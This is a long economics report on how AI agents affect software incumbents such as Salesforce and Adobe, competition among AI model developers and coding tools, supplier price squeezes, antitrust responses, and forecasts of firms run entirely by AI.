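Design companies see AI developers as a more direct threat. In April, visitors to an Adobe conference told TechTarget that customers renewing their Adobe contracts might threaten to switch to Anthropic's Claude Design, even though it had far fewer features. Salesforce faces a less obvious risk. Replit, which makes a coding agent, has built its own interface to its Salesforce data, and Salesforce would find it hard to charge for employees who rarely log in.

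Some of the selling had little to do with this. Technology shares in general fell in October and November. AktienCheck reports two explanations for the selling on November 17. One is that a series of outages made investors think software companies were easy targets for misuse of AI. The other is that fund managers sold software shares to raise cash for Anthropic's stock market listing, which would explain the selling without Salesforce having lost any customers to Anthropic. A broad software fund fell 3.3 percent that day, about a third as much as Salesforce.

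### Sales kept growing

The latest results from Salesforce and ServiceNow show no sign of a collapse. Salesforce's figures come from Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026) and 东方财富网's *赛富时：2027财年第三财季营收116亿美元同比增13% 上调全年营收指引中值* (2026). ServiceNow's come from 钛媒体's *ServiceNow绩后重挫超24%，拖累美股AI应用软件股下跌* and 24/7 Wall St.'s *ServiceNow Q3 2026* (2026). Changes are year over year.

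| | Salesforce, quarter to October | ServiceNow, quarter to September |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion, +13% | $4.11 billion, +20.5% |
| Contracted revenue due within a year | $33.6 billion, +14% | $13.65 billion, +20.5% |
| Operating margin | 22.8%, up from 21.3% | 9.5%, down from 17% |
| Net income | $2.03 billion, −2.5% | $277 million, −45% |

Acquisitions distort both columns. Salesforce's revenue includes $470 million from Informatica, a data management company it bought in November 2025. Without Informatica, revenue grew between 8 and 9 percent. The forecast of 8 to 10 percent growth that disappointed investors in December therefore mostly reflected the end of the boost from the purchase. ServiceNow's margin fell because of the cost of acquisitions, including the security company Armis. Excluding such costs, its profit rose about 5 percent, and it raised its forecast for the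 year, according to 金融界's *ServiceNow(NOW.US)Q3净利润同比下滑近45%至2.77亿美元 股价盘后跌超18%* (2026).

Adobe's results were weaker. Its subscriptions were worth $27.5 billion a year in its latest report, but it had added about 37 percent less to that total than a year earlier. Part of this slowdown was deliberate, because Adobe had put off price increases and offered more free versions to attract users.

Contracted revenue is the best of these measures for judging whether customers renew, since it would shrink if many of them left. But it mixes renewals with new sales, and it reacts slowly. If contracts last three years, only a third of customers can leave in any one year, so if 15 percent of those left, the vendor would lose just 5 percent of its revenue that year. Salesforce's longer commitments already look weaker, perhaps because customers want the freedom to switch. Its total contracted revenue rose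 by 10 percent, which means the part due after more than a year grew by only about 6 percent.

ServiceNow's shares fell 27 percent on a forecast that its contracted revenue would grow by 18.5 percent instead of 20.5. This looks like panic, but a small change in expected growth can justify a large fall. In the simplest formula for valuing a company whose cash flow grows at a steady rate,

value = next year's cash flow / (required return − growth rate)

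If investors require a 10 percent return and expect long-run growth of 6 percent, a company is worth 25 times its cash flow. If they lower their growth estimate to 4.5 percent, it is worth 18.2 times, which is 27 percent less. Investors can therefore be right to sell while sales are still rising, although their estimate may be wrong because nobody can measure growth ten years from now.

Sonnenfeld and colleagues think investors were wrong, at least about Salesforce. In their view, AI models are becoming interchangeable while customer data stays scarce, so cheaper AI makes the data more valuable. An AI agent trying to close a sale has to look up the customer's history, which most large companies keep in Salesforce. They cite Agentforce, Salesforce's agent product, which reached annualized sales of $1.5 billion within 18 months of launch. They accept that many other software companies look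 vulnerable.

Agentforce is growing fast but brings in only about 3 percent of Salesforce's revenue. Walmart can use its own sales records as it likes, but most of the data Salesforce stores belongs to its customers, who may export it or let another company's agent read it. The cost and trouble of switching to another provider protect Salesforce instead, but agents may reduce both.

### ArtCraft's copies of Adobe's programs

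In October, ArtCraft, which makes an AI image and video app, tested how far AI agents can copy commercial software. It released free, open-source versions of seven Adobe programs, including Photoshop, Premiere Pro and InDesign. According to *Crafting Apps* (2026), the first recorded code for each program dates from September 30 or October 1. The developers followed "clean-room" rules, which let them use published specifications and watch Adobe's programs run but not look inside them. This lowers the risk of infringing copyright, but not patents.

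InfoQ's *Developer behind the AI-Built Adobe Clones* (2026) reports that the developer used Claude Opus 5.5 to build copies of Adobe's programs and predicted that they would roughly match the originals within a month. He later told programmers on Hacker News that the copies were "not anywhere close to ready".

ArtCraft publishes estimates of its own progress on GitHub. *When rebuilding software gets cheap* (Neely, 2026) reports that in late November the estimates for PhotoCraft, its Photoshop copy, were about 76 percent for range of features but only 46 percent for readiness for professional use. The readiness estimate had been 45 percent six weeks earlier, in mid-October. ArtCraft kept adding programs during those weeks, and its *Capable open source tools* listed seventeen by late November, so the agents may have been working on other programs. The page still labels PhotoCraft an early alpha,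 an unfinished version for testing.

Reviewers found much the same gap. *ArtCraft review* (Popular AI, 2026) concluded that most professionals could not yet switch. PhotoCraft handled basic and moderate editing, and the copy of Illustrator was good enough for ordinary drawings. The copies of After Effects and InDesign had many of the familiar commands but broke down in real projects. In *Testing LightCraft*, Brennan (2026), an experienced user of Adobe's Lightroom, found the editing tools in ArtCraft's version very similar but wondered how the company would pay for its continued development.

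PhotoCraft's main weakness was its handling of Photoshop files. Designers send these files to each other, and an error in one can ruin a client's job. ArtCraft's *PhotoCraft* states that the program can open and save 134 of 135 real test files without changing any bytes, but Popular AI found complex Photoshop files unreliable. Both can be true, because a program can copy the parts of a file that it does not understand, and problems arise when someone tries to edit those parts. An agent can easily run the test with unchanged files thousands of times, but it can't so easily check whether an edited file still looks right to a designer.

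Many individual design studios could afford to finish PhotoCraft, if ArtCraft has estimated the remaining work correctly. Its plan allows 2,300 to 4,100 agent-hours to match Photoshop fully. An agent cost about $18 an hour in Epoch AI's experiment with the biology tools, and at that rate the work would cost between $41,000 and $74,000. But the developer's first forecast was badly wrong, and the estimate doesn't include the time people would need to find out what professionals need.

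ArtCraft's founder says people download its programs 1.7 million times a day. That figure may include updates, and someone who installs all seventeen programs may be counted seventeen times. It does not measure how many people have cancelled an Adobe subscription.

### What a copy lacks

An image editor is fairly easy to replace because one person can use it alone on files stored on a laptop. A program that runs part of a company is harder to replace, even when its screens and forms are easy to copy. Customers also pay its vendor for several things besides code, and these are complementary assets in Teece's sense.

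- Customer records. About 80 percent of the 500 largest American companies keep customer lists, deals and contracts in Salesforce, according to 林. A new program starts empty, and someone has to transfer years of records without losing or mixing up any of them.
- Integrations. The old program exchanges data with billing, e-mail, payroll and perhaps dozens of other systems. Each connection has to work on the day of the switch.
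- Compliance. A bank or hospital usually wants proof that outside auditors have checked how a supplier protects data. A folder of free code has no company behind it to audit.
- Support. When the system stops at three in the morning, the customer wants someone whose job is to fix it.
- Liability. A vendor can promise in a contract to keep the system running and to pay compensation if it fails. Open-source licences normally exclude any such promise.

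Coding agents can help with records and integrations, since moving data and connecting programs mostly means writing code. They help less with compliance and liability, which depend on a company that has something to lose. A well-funded entrant can pay for audits, insurance and support staff, but those expenses come on top of the cost of copying the code.

A copy can reduce an incumbent's income even if nobody adopts it. Suppose a company pays a vendor $2 million a year and could run a free copy for $500,000 a year, but moving would cost $6 million, including staff training and a period of running both systems. Over four years, both choices cost $8 million, so the company has no reason to move. If agents halve the cost of moving, the four-year cost of switching falls to $5 million. To keep the customer, the vendor must cut its price to $1.25 million a year, or by 38 percent. Neely similarly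 argues that a believable alternative is worth money to a buyer who never intends to switch. In this example the incumbent keeps its position but loses more than a third of its revenue, which would justify lower share prices even if the market leader stayed the same.

### Whether incumbents replace their own products

Established firms can respond by selling AI agents themselves, but this may destroy part of their existing business. Two classic theories make conflicting predictions about whether established firms will invest more than newcomers do.

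Kenneth Arrow argued in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that a monopolist gains less from an innovation than a firm with no existing profits, because the new profits partly replace the old ones. Economists call this the replacement effect. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery replied in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982) that if a rival will otherwise get the innovation, the monopolist should be willing to pay more for it than the rival would, because the monopolist has more to lose.

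For example, a vendor with per-employee pricing might charge $1,000 a year for each of 1 million users. If someone then develops an agent that does 60 percent of these users' work, customers need only 400,000 users. Before running costs, the yearly revenues might be as follows.

| Who sells the agent | Incumbent | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $1,000 million | 0 |
| Only the incumbent | $400 million from users + $700 million from agents | 0 |
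| Only the newcomer | $320 million from users | $500 million from agents |

When the newcomer sells the agent, the two firms compete and both charge lower prices, so together they earn $820 million, less than the $1,100 million the incumbent would earn alone.

In Arrow's case, the incumbent expects no rival, and the agent raises its revenue by only $100 million a year, from $1,000 million to $1,100 million. A newcomer would gain $500 million, so it has five times as much reason to invest. In the case that Gilbert and Newbery describe, the newcomer is certain to launch the agent unless the incumbent gets it first. The incumbent's revenue would then be $1,100 million a year if it got the agent first and $320 million if the newcomer did, so it should pay up to $780 million a year to be first. The newcomer should pay only up to $500 million.

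The argument depends on the incumbent being able to shut the rival out, for instance by holding a patent or buying the only start-up with the technology. Drug companies can sometimes do this, but it is harder in software when anyone with a coding agent can try to build a competing product. Suppose the newcomer launches its agent whatever the incumbent does, and the incumbent ends up with $300 million from users and $200 million from agents. The incumbent still does better by selling an agent than by doing nothing, but the gain falls from $780 million to $180 million. Buying the newcomer would not help for long, because other start-ups would enter in the hope of being bought for the same price.

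Uncertainty also favours newcomers. Jennifer Reinganum showed in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1983) that if nobody knows who will succeed first, and the innovation is big enough to displace the old product, the incumbent invests less than its challenger. The incumbent has less reason to hurry because it keeps earning profits from the old product until someone succeeds.

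The established companies have risked sales of their old products rather than simply protecting them. Salesforce sells agents that may reduce its number of paying users. Adobe accepted slower growth in subscriptions, and more than 100 million people now use free versions of its creative tools. This makes sense if Adobe expects that rivals would otherwise win those people. Both companies appear to be responding to the threat that Gilbert and Newbery describe, although neither can shut its rivals out.

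How much they spend on engineering with AI is harder to see, but Salesforce's accounts show that share buybacks are a large competing use of its money. Its earnings per share rose by 13 percent while its net income fell by 2.5 percent, so its share count must have fallen by about 14 percent, or 130 million. At $200 each, buying back that many shares would cost $26 billion, more than half of its annual revenue. In early November, S&P lowered Salesforce's credit rating from A+ to A, citing its acquisitions and payments to shareholders.

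## AI developers and the coding tools built on their models

Business software companies and their challengers mostly rent AI models from a small group of developers, which spend far more on compute than their customers do. This spending has kept most newcomers from building a leading model, but no developer has stayed ahead for long. The lead has also changed in coding tools, where the developers now compete with some of their customers.

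### What a leading model costs

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. By 2025, outside estimates put the cost of a competitive model at hundreds of millions of dollars, with billions expected later. Such figures usually cover only the final training run. A developer also pays for experiments, failed runs, staff and the chips that run its models for customers.

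Data centres cost much more. By one estimate, a site that draws one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs $45 billion including its chips and takes one to two years to build. A five-gigawatt site would cost about $200 billion, including $140 billion for computing hardware. The OECD's brief of June 2026 puts capital spending by the five largest American technology firms at $400 billion in 2025 and forecasts $660 billion for 2026. Joshi reports plans for just four of these firms that already exceed that forecast.

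Customers spend much less than this on AI. In Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, the analyst Azeem Azhar estimates that they spent $110 billion on generative AI outside China in the year to June 2026. The two amounts are not directly comparable, because data centres last for years and are also used for other work. But the gap suggests that a new developer would need investors who can wait a long time for a return.

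### Why a better method may not be enough

Some observers think these costs have already closed the market to newcomers. A better training method may not make up for an entrant's small budget, because a method that works well with little compute usually works even better with a lot, and established developers can copy it before the entrant can build comparable data centres.

If an entrant with a tenth of an incumbent's compute finds a method that makes each chip 15 times as effective, it can do 1.5 times the incumbent's work. The incumbent regains its tenfold lead if it copies the method within six months. Even with $45 billion in the bank, the entrant would need at least another six months to finish its first large site.

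Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are the usual example of such copying. OpenAI introduced its first, o1, in September 2024, and other developers soon had their own. DeepSeek, a Chinese company with far less compute than OpenAI, was one of the quickest, releasing R1 in January 2025. The argument leaves out cases like this, in which a poorer firm copies a richer one. Copying prevents an entrant from keeping a lead, but it also lets entrants follow an incumbent cheaply.

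The argument also assumes that an entrant has to build its own data centres, when it can rent them or find a partner that owns some.

### Newcomers that reached the front

Google researchers invented the transformer in 2017, and Google had more money, data and computing capacity than any start-up. Even so, OpenAI was the first to turn the invention into a hugely popular product, ChatGPT. Three younger companies have since challenged both.

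| Developer | Founded | Main source of compute or money | Position it reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2015 | Microsoft | Best model for most of 2022 to early 2024 |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Amazon and Google | Half of use on OpenRouter in early 2025 |
| xAI | 2023 | Elon Musk and other investors | Largest share on OpenRouter in late 2025 |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | A Chinese hedge fund | A fifth of use on OpenRouter at its peak in 2025 |

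The rankings come from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025). OpenRouter is an online marketplace where app developers send requests to hundreds of models. Its customers are mostly young technology companies, and programming makes up nearly half of recent use, so its market shares do not describe the whole market. Demirer and colleagues checked many of their findings against customer data from Microsoft's cloud service. Fradkin also works for Amazon, and two of his co-authors work for Microsoft.

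The lead on standard tests of ability began to change more often as competitors caught up. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each stayed on top for about a year, but from 2024 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI overtook one another in smaller steps. Usage shifted between models even faster. The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025, none of which existed in February, had about 60 percent of use. Google's money had not kept it ahead of OpenAI, but it probably helped the company recover to just over 40 percent of use by the middle of 2025.

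These changes may overstate how easily a developer can lose its customers. When Anthropic released a new version of its Sonnet model, most of the new version's users came from older versions of Sonnet. According to MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, this is the usual pattern, and new models rarely draw demand from another developer's users. In Microsoft's data, about half of the firms used more than one model in mid-2025, up from a quarter two years earlier, but most of those firms still gave over 90 percent of their work to one model. Total use was growing so fast that a newcomer could gain share by winning new work, but once growth slows, it will have to persuade customers to switch.

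### Many more models, but few expensive ones

The number of companies with a model on OpenRouter nearly doubled during 2025, from 43 to 85. Almost all the newcomers released open-weight models. Only ten companies offered closed models, which bring in most of the money, and that number did not change between April and December.

Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, two start-ups founded by former OpenAI leaders, had each raised about $2 billion by mid-2025. That is a large sum for a new company, but less than a twentieth of the estimated cost of a one-gigawatt data centre.

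The OECD found rapid entry over a longer period. The number of developers of language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and the number of models they offered rose from 22 to 453. A developer is on what the OECD calls the economic frontier if nobody offers a better model at the same price. The number of developers on this frontier rose from two to eight over three years, and most stayed there for only a few months at a time. But a developer can reach it with a cheap, mediocre model, so the eight are not necessarily all competing to offer the best model.

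The top of the market resembles John Sutton's contest in quality. Demand and spending have grown enormously, but the number of leading firms has stayed small, and they compete more on quality than on price. Closed models usually keep their launch price until a better version replaces them at about the same price, as when Claude 4 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On OpenRouter, the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly level through 2025 while the models they used became more capable.

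The price of a fixed level of AI ability fell very fast. Demirer and colleagues found that the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 cost a thousandth as much after two years, so the price halved about every ten weeks. Estimates based on well-known models range from a tenfold to a fiftyfold fall. The thousandfold figure is higher because it uses the cheapest model with a similar test score, which may be worse at work the tests do not cover. On any of these estimates, a developer that stopped improving its models would soon have little of value to sell.

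### What open-weight competitors can earn

Open-weight models are a cheap way to enter the market. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of V3, the base for R1, would have cost $5.6 million at chip rental prices. That excludes earlier research and the cost of buying the chips, but it is still far below the figure for GPT-4, which came out more than a year and a half earlier.

Open-weight models are close behind the leading models in ability, at least in security work. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute put the lag there at four to seven months. It may be longer in other kinds of work.

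Open-weight models cost about 90 percent less than closed models with the same test scores, but closed models still account for most use on OpenRouter. The open-weight share there rose from 25 percent in January 2025 to 45 percent in August, then fell back to 25 percent by December as xAI's cheap closed coding model became popular. If open-weight models process a quarter of all tokens at a tenth of the price of closed ones, they receive only about 3 percent of the spending. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the tests may miss differences in quality, or that buyers may worry about privacy, support or an unfamiliar brand.

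The developer of an open-weight model may not receive even that 3 percent. Anyone with enough chips can download the model and sell access to it, and by late 2025 at least ten companies were doing so for each of 14 popular models. In Teece's terms, the invention is easy to copy, so the profit goes to others. Open-weight developers therefore put pressure on their richer competitors' prices, but need another source of money for their next model.

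Competition from open models puts pressure on closed developers mainly in the middle of the market. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, describes an economic model in which customers with simple needs move to the cheap open alternative, while the most demanding ones stay with the premium model. The closed developer's best response is to lower its prices for customers in between. It can keep its top price unchanged, which fits what Demirer and colleagues observed. Programmers mostly use models near the top in capability, whereas people use much weaker models for translation and role-play.

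### Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj's prediction

Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, applied Teece's theory to AI developers in 2024. They predicted that patents and secrecy would not keep newcomers out for long, but that control of complementary assets would. They named six:

- a computing system for training models;
- the capacity to run models for customers;
- safety and governance procedures;
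- influence over the tests that people use to compare models;
- large collections of data that are not public;
- information from users that makes the model better, which attracts more users.

They expected the owners of these assets to confine newcomers to the "application layer", meaning products built on someone else's model. They compared this to smartphone apps, which anyone can make even though Apple and Google control the phones. They thought the best hope for open competition was a "rogue" technology giant that released its models freely for its own strategic reasons, and they named Meta as the candidate.

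They were right about closed models, since no new developer of these appeared on OpenRouter for most of 2025, and right that compute would matter more than secrecy. But the owners of compute did not keep Anthropic out of the market. Amazon invested $8 billion in it, and Google also invested, because both wanted a strong model to sell to their cloud customers and wanted Anthropic to use their chips. Owners of an asset have less power over newcomers when they compete with each other to supply it.

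The open competition they hoped for came largely from China. DeepSeek belongs to a hedge fund rather than a technology giant. Alibaba fits their description better because it is a large cloud company that gives away its Qwen models and can sell the computing power to run them. By mid-2025, Alibaba and Google had each released more than 50 models, more than anyone else.

User data has protected established firms less than Azoulay and colleagues feared, at least in programming. Microsoft's GitHub Copilot had years to learn from its users before Claude Code existed, but Claude Code still overtook it. Newcomers have not escaped competition by building applications either, because the model developers now build them too.

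### Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code and Codex

GitHub Copilot went on general sale in 2022, using a model from OpenAI. At first it suggested the next few lines of code. Microsoft owned GitHub, where most open-source developers keep their code, and made the most popular code editor, so Copilot had unusually strong distribution from the start.

Anysphere, a start-up founded in 2022, made Cursor by rebuilding the open-source version of Microsoft's editor around AI, so programmers could switch without learning a new program. Cursor let users choose among models from several developers. The developers then released their own agents, starting with Anthropic's Claude Code in February 2025 and OpenAI's Codex a few months later.

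JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers. The table shows how many used each tool at work, and many developers use more than one.

| Tool | Owner | Earlier share | May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic | 18% (January 2026) | 39% |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft | 29% (mid-2025) | 21% |
| Codex | OpenAI | 3% (January 2026) | 16% |
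| Cursor | Anysphere, now SpaceX | 18% (January 2026) | 12% |
| JetBrains AI and Junie | JetBrains | not given | 9% |
| OpenCode | Open-source project | not given | 7% |
| Antigravity | Google | about the same | 6% |

Microsoft's distribution made Copilot familiar but did not keep it in the lead. In a JetBrains survey, 79 percent of developers had heard of Copilot, nearly four times as many as used it. About four in five Claude Code users called it their main tool. JetBrains sells competing tools, though its own did not rank very highly in the survey.

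A count of code on GitHub makes the market look far more concentrated. Amplifying (2026) attributes 83 percent of the identifiable work of coding agents in public projects to Claude Code, and 94 percent to the top three tools. But the count uses different units for different tools, and it includes only work that publicly shows which agent did it. It also excludes companies' private code, where most of the paid work happens.

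Copilot's revenue may be doing better than its share of users. GitHub now charges by usage, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in October that customers' use of credits for its agent features had more than doubled (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). Microsoft also earns money when other companies' AI products run in its data centres. Its cloud business was growing faster in the same quarter, but so was its spending (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*).

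Cursor had an estimated $4 billion in annualized revenue by May 2026, according to Sacra's *SpaceX Buys Cursor to Own Coding Stack*. In April, SpaceX, which had merged with xAI, secured the right either to buy Cursor for $60 billion or to pay $10 billion to work with it. It chose to buy, and the deal took effect on August 14. WTOP's *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026) suggests that Cursor's reach among expert engineers was part of the attraction. xAI also needed staff after losing dozens of engineers and data trainers, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to catch OpenAI and Anthropic*.

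SpaceX therefore paid about 15 times annual revenue for a company whose share of developers was falling. The largest drop was in China, from 28 to 16 percent, so part of the decline may have had local causes. Azoulay and colleagues expected the owners of scarce assets to dictate terms to application companies. In this case the scarce asset was the application company's customer base, and SpaceX, which had plenty of chips, paid heavily to acquire it. Anysphere's investors did well, but Cursor is no longer an independent challenger.

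### Buying from a competitor

Before the sale, Cursor depended on Anthropic and OpenAI for models while competing with their coding tools. A supplier that competes with its customer can squeeze the customer's margins by charging a high price for the input and a low price for its own finished product.

Suppose a programmer uses tokens that cost a model developer $35 a month to produce. The developer sells them to an independent tool maker for $70. Either firm needs another $20 a month for support, sales and improvements to the tool.

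| Monthly amount per programmer | Independent tool at $100 | Developer's tool at $100 | Independent tool at $85 | Developer's tool at $85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of tokens | $70 | $35 | $70 | $35 |
| Other costs | $20 | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| Profit | $10 | $45 | −$5 | $30 |

At $100 both firms make money. If the developer cuts its price to $85, the tool maker must either match it and lose $5 per programmer, or keep its price and lose customers. It could be just as good at making tools and still fail. It survives only if

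price of the finished tool − price of the tokens ≥ its other costs

Yet the squeeze costs the developer money. It earns $35 a month on the tokens it sells for each of the tool maker's users, but only $30 if that user moves to the developer's own tool at $85. A developer might accept losing $5 a month per user to remove a competitor and raise the price later.

The developer has a more ordinary reason to cut its price when the tool maker buys from several suppliers. If only 40 percent of the tool maker's tokens come from the developer, each of the tool maker's users is worth $14 a month to the developer, which gains $16 by winning that user at $85. It would then want to cut its price even if it had no wish to drive anyone out of business. It could also avoid an obvious price cut by including more tokens in a flat monthly subscription.

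Buying from several suppliers can thus provoke a price war, but it also lets the tool maker cut its costs to stay profitable. If it moves half the work to open-weight models at a tenth of the price, its token bill falls from $70 to $38.50, and it earns $26.50 per programmer even when it charges $85. This works only if programmers don't notice a fall in quality on that half of the work. The tool maker can also build its own model. Cursor had one, called Composer, and Cursor (2026) described access to SpaceX's chips as the main benefit of the sale, because it could then build stronger models that cost less to run.

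A supplier can also stop selling. On August 28, two weeks after SpaceX completed the purchase, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would end its contract with Cursor. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* proposes November 12 as the shutoff date and rules out supplying future models in the meantime. OpenAI says it is ending the contract because it cannot trust SpaceX to keep to its terms, and points out that Musk admitted under oath that xAI had broken OpenAI's terms of service.

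The Information's *OpenAI Pulls Its AI Models From SpaceX-Owned Cursor* treats the decision as an escalation of the feud between Altman and Musk, so competition may not have been the main motive. But Anthropic had done something similar in June 2025, when it cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to its models after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf, another coding tool. In both cases, a supplier withdrew access because of who owned the tool maker or might soon own it. A start-up that relies on rented models therefore has to consider how its suppliers would react to each possible buyer, and this risk may lower its sale price.

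No leading AI developer has promised to stay out of its customers' markets, as TSMC does.

### Whether unreleased models widen the lead

AI developers, unlike other firms, can use their models to build better ones, and they can do this before anyone else has access. Anthropic had Mythos Preview by April 2026 but did not offer the public a model of that class until June. When OpenAI wrote to SpaceX in August, it was preparing a model called Astra that customers could not yet use.

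A head start of this kind could grow by itself. Suppose a developer has a model for L months before its competitors have anything as good, and the model lets it do research s times as fast as they can. By the end of those months its lead has grown from L to s × L. Competitors then recover a fraction k of the lead by copying what they can see. The lead in the next round is

L × s × (1 − k)

If a developer with a three-month lead does research 1.5 times as fast and competitors recover a fifth of the lead, its next lead is 3.6 months, and the lead keeps growing by 20 percent each round. If competitors recover half, the next lead is 2.25 months, and it keeps shrinking. A small difference in how much competitors can copy can therefore determine whether the lead grows or shrinks.

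The speed is hard to measure from outside. METR's pilot offers a rough figure: participants worked on AI training code, and those with the newer model were about 1.8 times as fast. Much of the other work in AI research consists of waiting for experiments to run and deciding which ones to try, and a better coding agent helps less with both. If half of all AI research were like the work in the pilot, and the rest went no faster, research as a whole would be only 1.3 times as fast. The lead would then grow only if competitors recovered less than about 22 percent of it per round.

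The OECD lists self-improving AI among the risks to competition, along with selective access to the best models, but does not estimate its effect. The available evidence does not show that a developer's lead compounds. Developers were still replacing one another at the economic frontier every few months in early 2026. Open-weight models had a shorter lag in security work in July than in 2025, although their developers have weaker models to help with research.

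However, this evidence covers only models that the public can use or that outsiders have tested. A developer could be gaining a lead with a model it uses only internally, and the rankings would not show it until release. To detect this, outsiders would need to know how long developers use their models internally before release and how much that speeds up their research.

Even a growing lead might not determine which developer comes first. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have unreleased models to use internally, so each gains on companies outside the group but not necessarily on the other two. Internal use is therefore more likely to keep the group small than to keep the same company on top.

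### What competition authorities have done

Authorities have mostly studied the partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies, and let them continue. In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission demanded information from Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic. A year later, its staff reported that developers had to spend much of the money they received on their partner's cloud services. They warned that such deals could make it harder for developers to switch clouds and for other firms to get compute or skilled people.

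Britain's Competition and Markets Authority looked at the same partnerships under its merger rules. It decided in 2024 that it could not investigate Amazon's or Google's investment in Anthropic further, because neither qualified as a merger. In March 2025, it reached the same conclusion about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. It accepted that Microsoft had strong influence over OpenAI, but found that Microsoft did not control it.

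In September 2025, a US federal judge who had found that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search barred it from making exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini app. The judge aimed to prevent Google from using payments to phone makers to protect itself from AI competitors, as it had done against rival search engines.

The OECD recommends that authorities watch acquisitions and partnerships closely and make it easier for newcomers to get compute, data and skilled staff. It warns that acting early may hamper innovation, while acting late may leave a few companies too well established to challenge.

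A tool maker caught in a price squeeze by its model supplier would have better prospects in a European court than in an American one. The US Supreme Court ruled in *linkLine* in 2009 that a squeeze is not illegal in itself if the supplier had no duty to sell the input and its retail price is not below cost. The European Court of Justice ruled in *TeliaSonera* in 2011 that a squeeze can be an abuse even if the customer could do without the input. But the European rule applies only to a dominant supplier, and dominance is hard to prove while Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and a dozen open-weight developers offer models that can write code.

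## Firms run entirely by AI

People still decide what AI agents should build and check what they produce, and the time this takes has limited how much a firm can achieve with a large compute budget. In the most sweeping version of the argument that AI spending protects established firms, this limit disappears because AI does all the work in a firm, including management, better and more cheaply than humans can. Firms could then buy everything they need, and those with the most money might never lose their lead.

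Small teams have already beaten much richer firms, and AI agents now do a good deal of engineering. But no large company runs without people yet, so the claims that AI will take over the rest of the work and that today's leaders would then stay ahead are both forecasts.

### Why rich firms have lost to poor ones

Competitors with less money sometimes win. In 1903 the Wright brothers, who funded their experiments from their bicycle business, flew before Samuel Langley, who had $50,000 from the US War Department. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin in 2000 and could fund it from a fortune of billions, but SpaceX, which started two years later, overtook it by a wide margin. The second example is less clear-cut, because SpaceX also raised large sums from investors and won government contracts.

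Rich firms struggle to hire the best people partly because they can't recognise them. Only a good engineer can judge another, so managers who aren't good engineers rely on credentials. Outstanding people are also rare, and many care more about a particular project than about pay, or would rather start their own company. Venture capitalists pay high prices for shares in these start-ups because a few good people can sometimes beat a competitor with far more money.

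AI that could replace all human labour would remove these difficulties. Once somebody had found an AI that was an outstanding researcher, anyone with enough chips could run a thousand copies of it, and the copies would work on payroll software as readily as on rockets. Newcomers would lose the advantage that used to make up for their lack of money. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) warn that today's power structures may become permanent, with no way for people to rise.

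Established firms could also copy newcomers faster. Google could have agents look for any new software product that makes money, copy it and offer the copy to its existing users. At present this would take too much of its managers' and engineers' time, which gives a start-up a chance to find customers first. The copies of Adobe's programs suggest that agents can already reproduce many features quickly, though not yet to a professional standard.

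However, this reasoning applies mostly to the divide between people who own capital and people who don't, and much less to firms. If an investor moves $1 billion from an old company to a new one that overtakes it, the investor stays rich and the old company loses its lead. A permanent class of wealthy owners could therefore exist even if leading firms were replaced quickly.

### Copying the best workers and managers

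In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes advantages that would belong to the firms themselves. He points out that a human company cannot copy a brilliant engineer or a team that works unusually well together. An automated firm could copy the AI equivalent with all its skill and experience, and put the same team on a thousand projects at once. Google could replace its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI chief executive, which would review every change to the code and answer every customer. The copies would report what they learned to a central AI, which could pass it on to all the others.

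Some of these advantages grow with a firm's size. Suppose it costs $1 billion to train an AI engineer that knows a firm's products thoroughly. A firm that runs a million copies pays $1,000 per copy, while a firm that runs a thousand pays $1 million. Good decisions are also worth more to a large firm. If better planning raises profit by 1 percent, a firm that earns $100 billion gains $1 billion, while one earning $100 million gains $1 million.

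Patel suggests that Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on compute for its AI chief executive. Google's parent company made about that much profit in 2024, so the compute would have had to bring in as much again to cover its cost.

The saving on training depends on who owns the trained AI. If an AI developer trains the engineer and rents it to everyone at the same price, a small firm pays no more per copy than a large one. A large firm has an advantage only in knowledge that it keeps to itself. Patel expects such knowledge to become firms' main protection once labour is easy to copy. General Motors could run AI engineers as good as Tesla's, but it would still lack Tesla's self-driving model and the driving data behind it. Bessen makes a similar point about large firms' private software.

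Patel does not think one giant firm would inevitably take over the economy. Firms grow when organising work internally is cheaper than buying it from others, and AI would make internal work much cheaper. But a firm also needs profits and losses to judge whether its plans are any good, and a firm that grows too large may drift away from what customers want. Patel was only "25% sure" that the essay roughly describes how such firms would work.

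Drago and Laine describe how an existing company might come to be run entirely by AI. It first hires fewer junior staff, then lays off one layer of employees after another until only the top executives remain. In a few companies, the board then replaces the executives too. They call this last step their most speculative, and think that long-range planning, taste and local knowledge may keep human chief executives useful. Regulators, unions and sceptical managers could slow the earlier steps. A new firm has nobody to lay off, so it could start without staff while an incumbent was still negotiating its first round of cuts.

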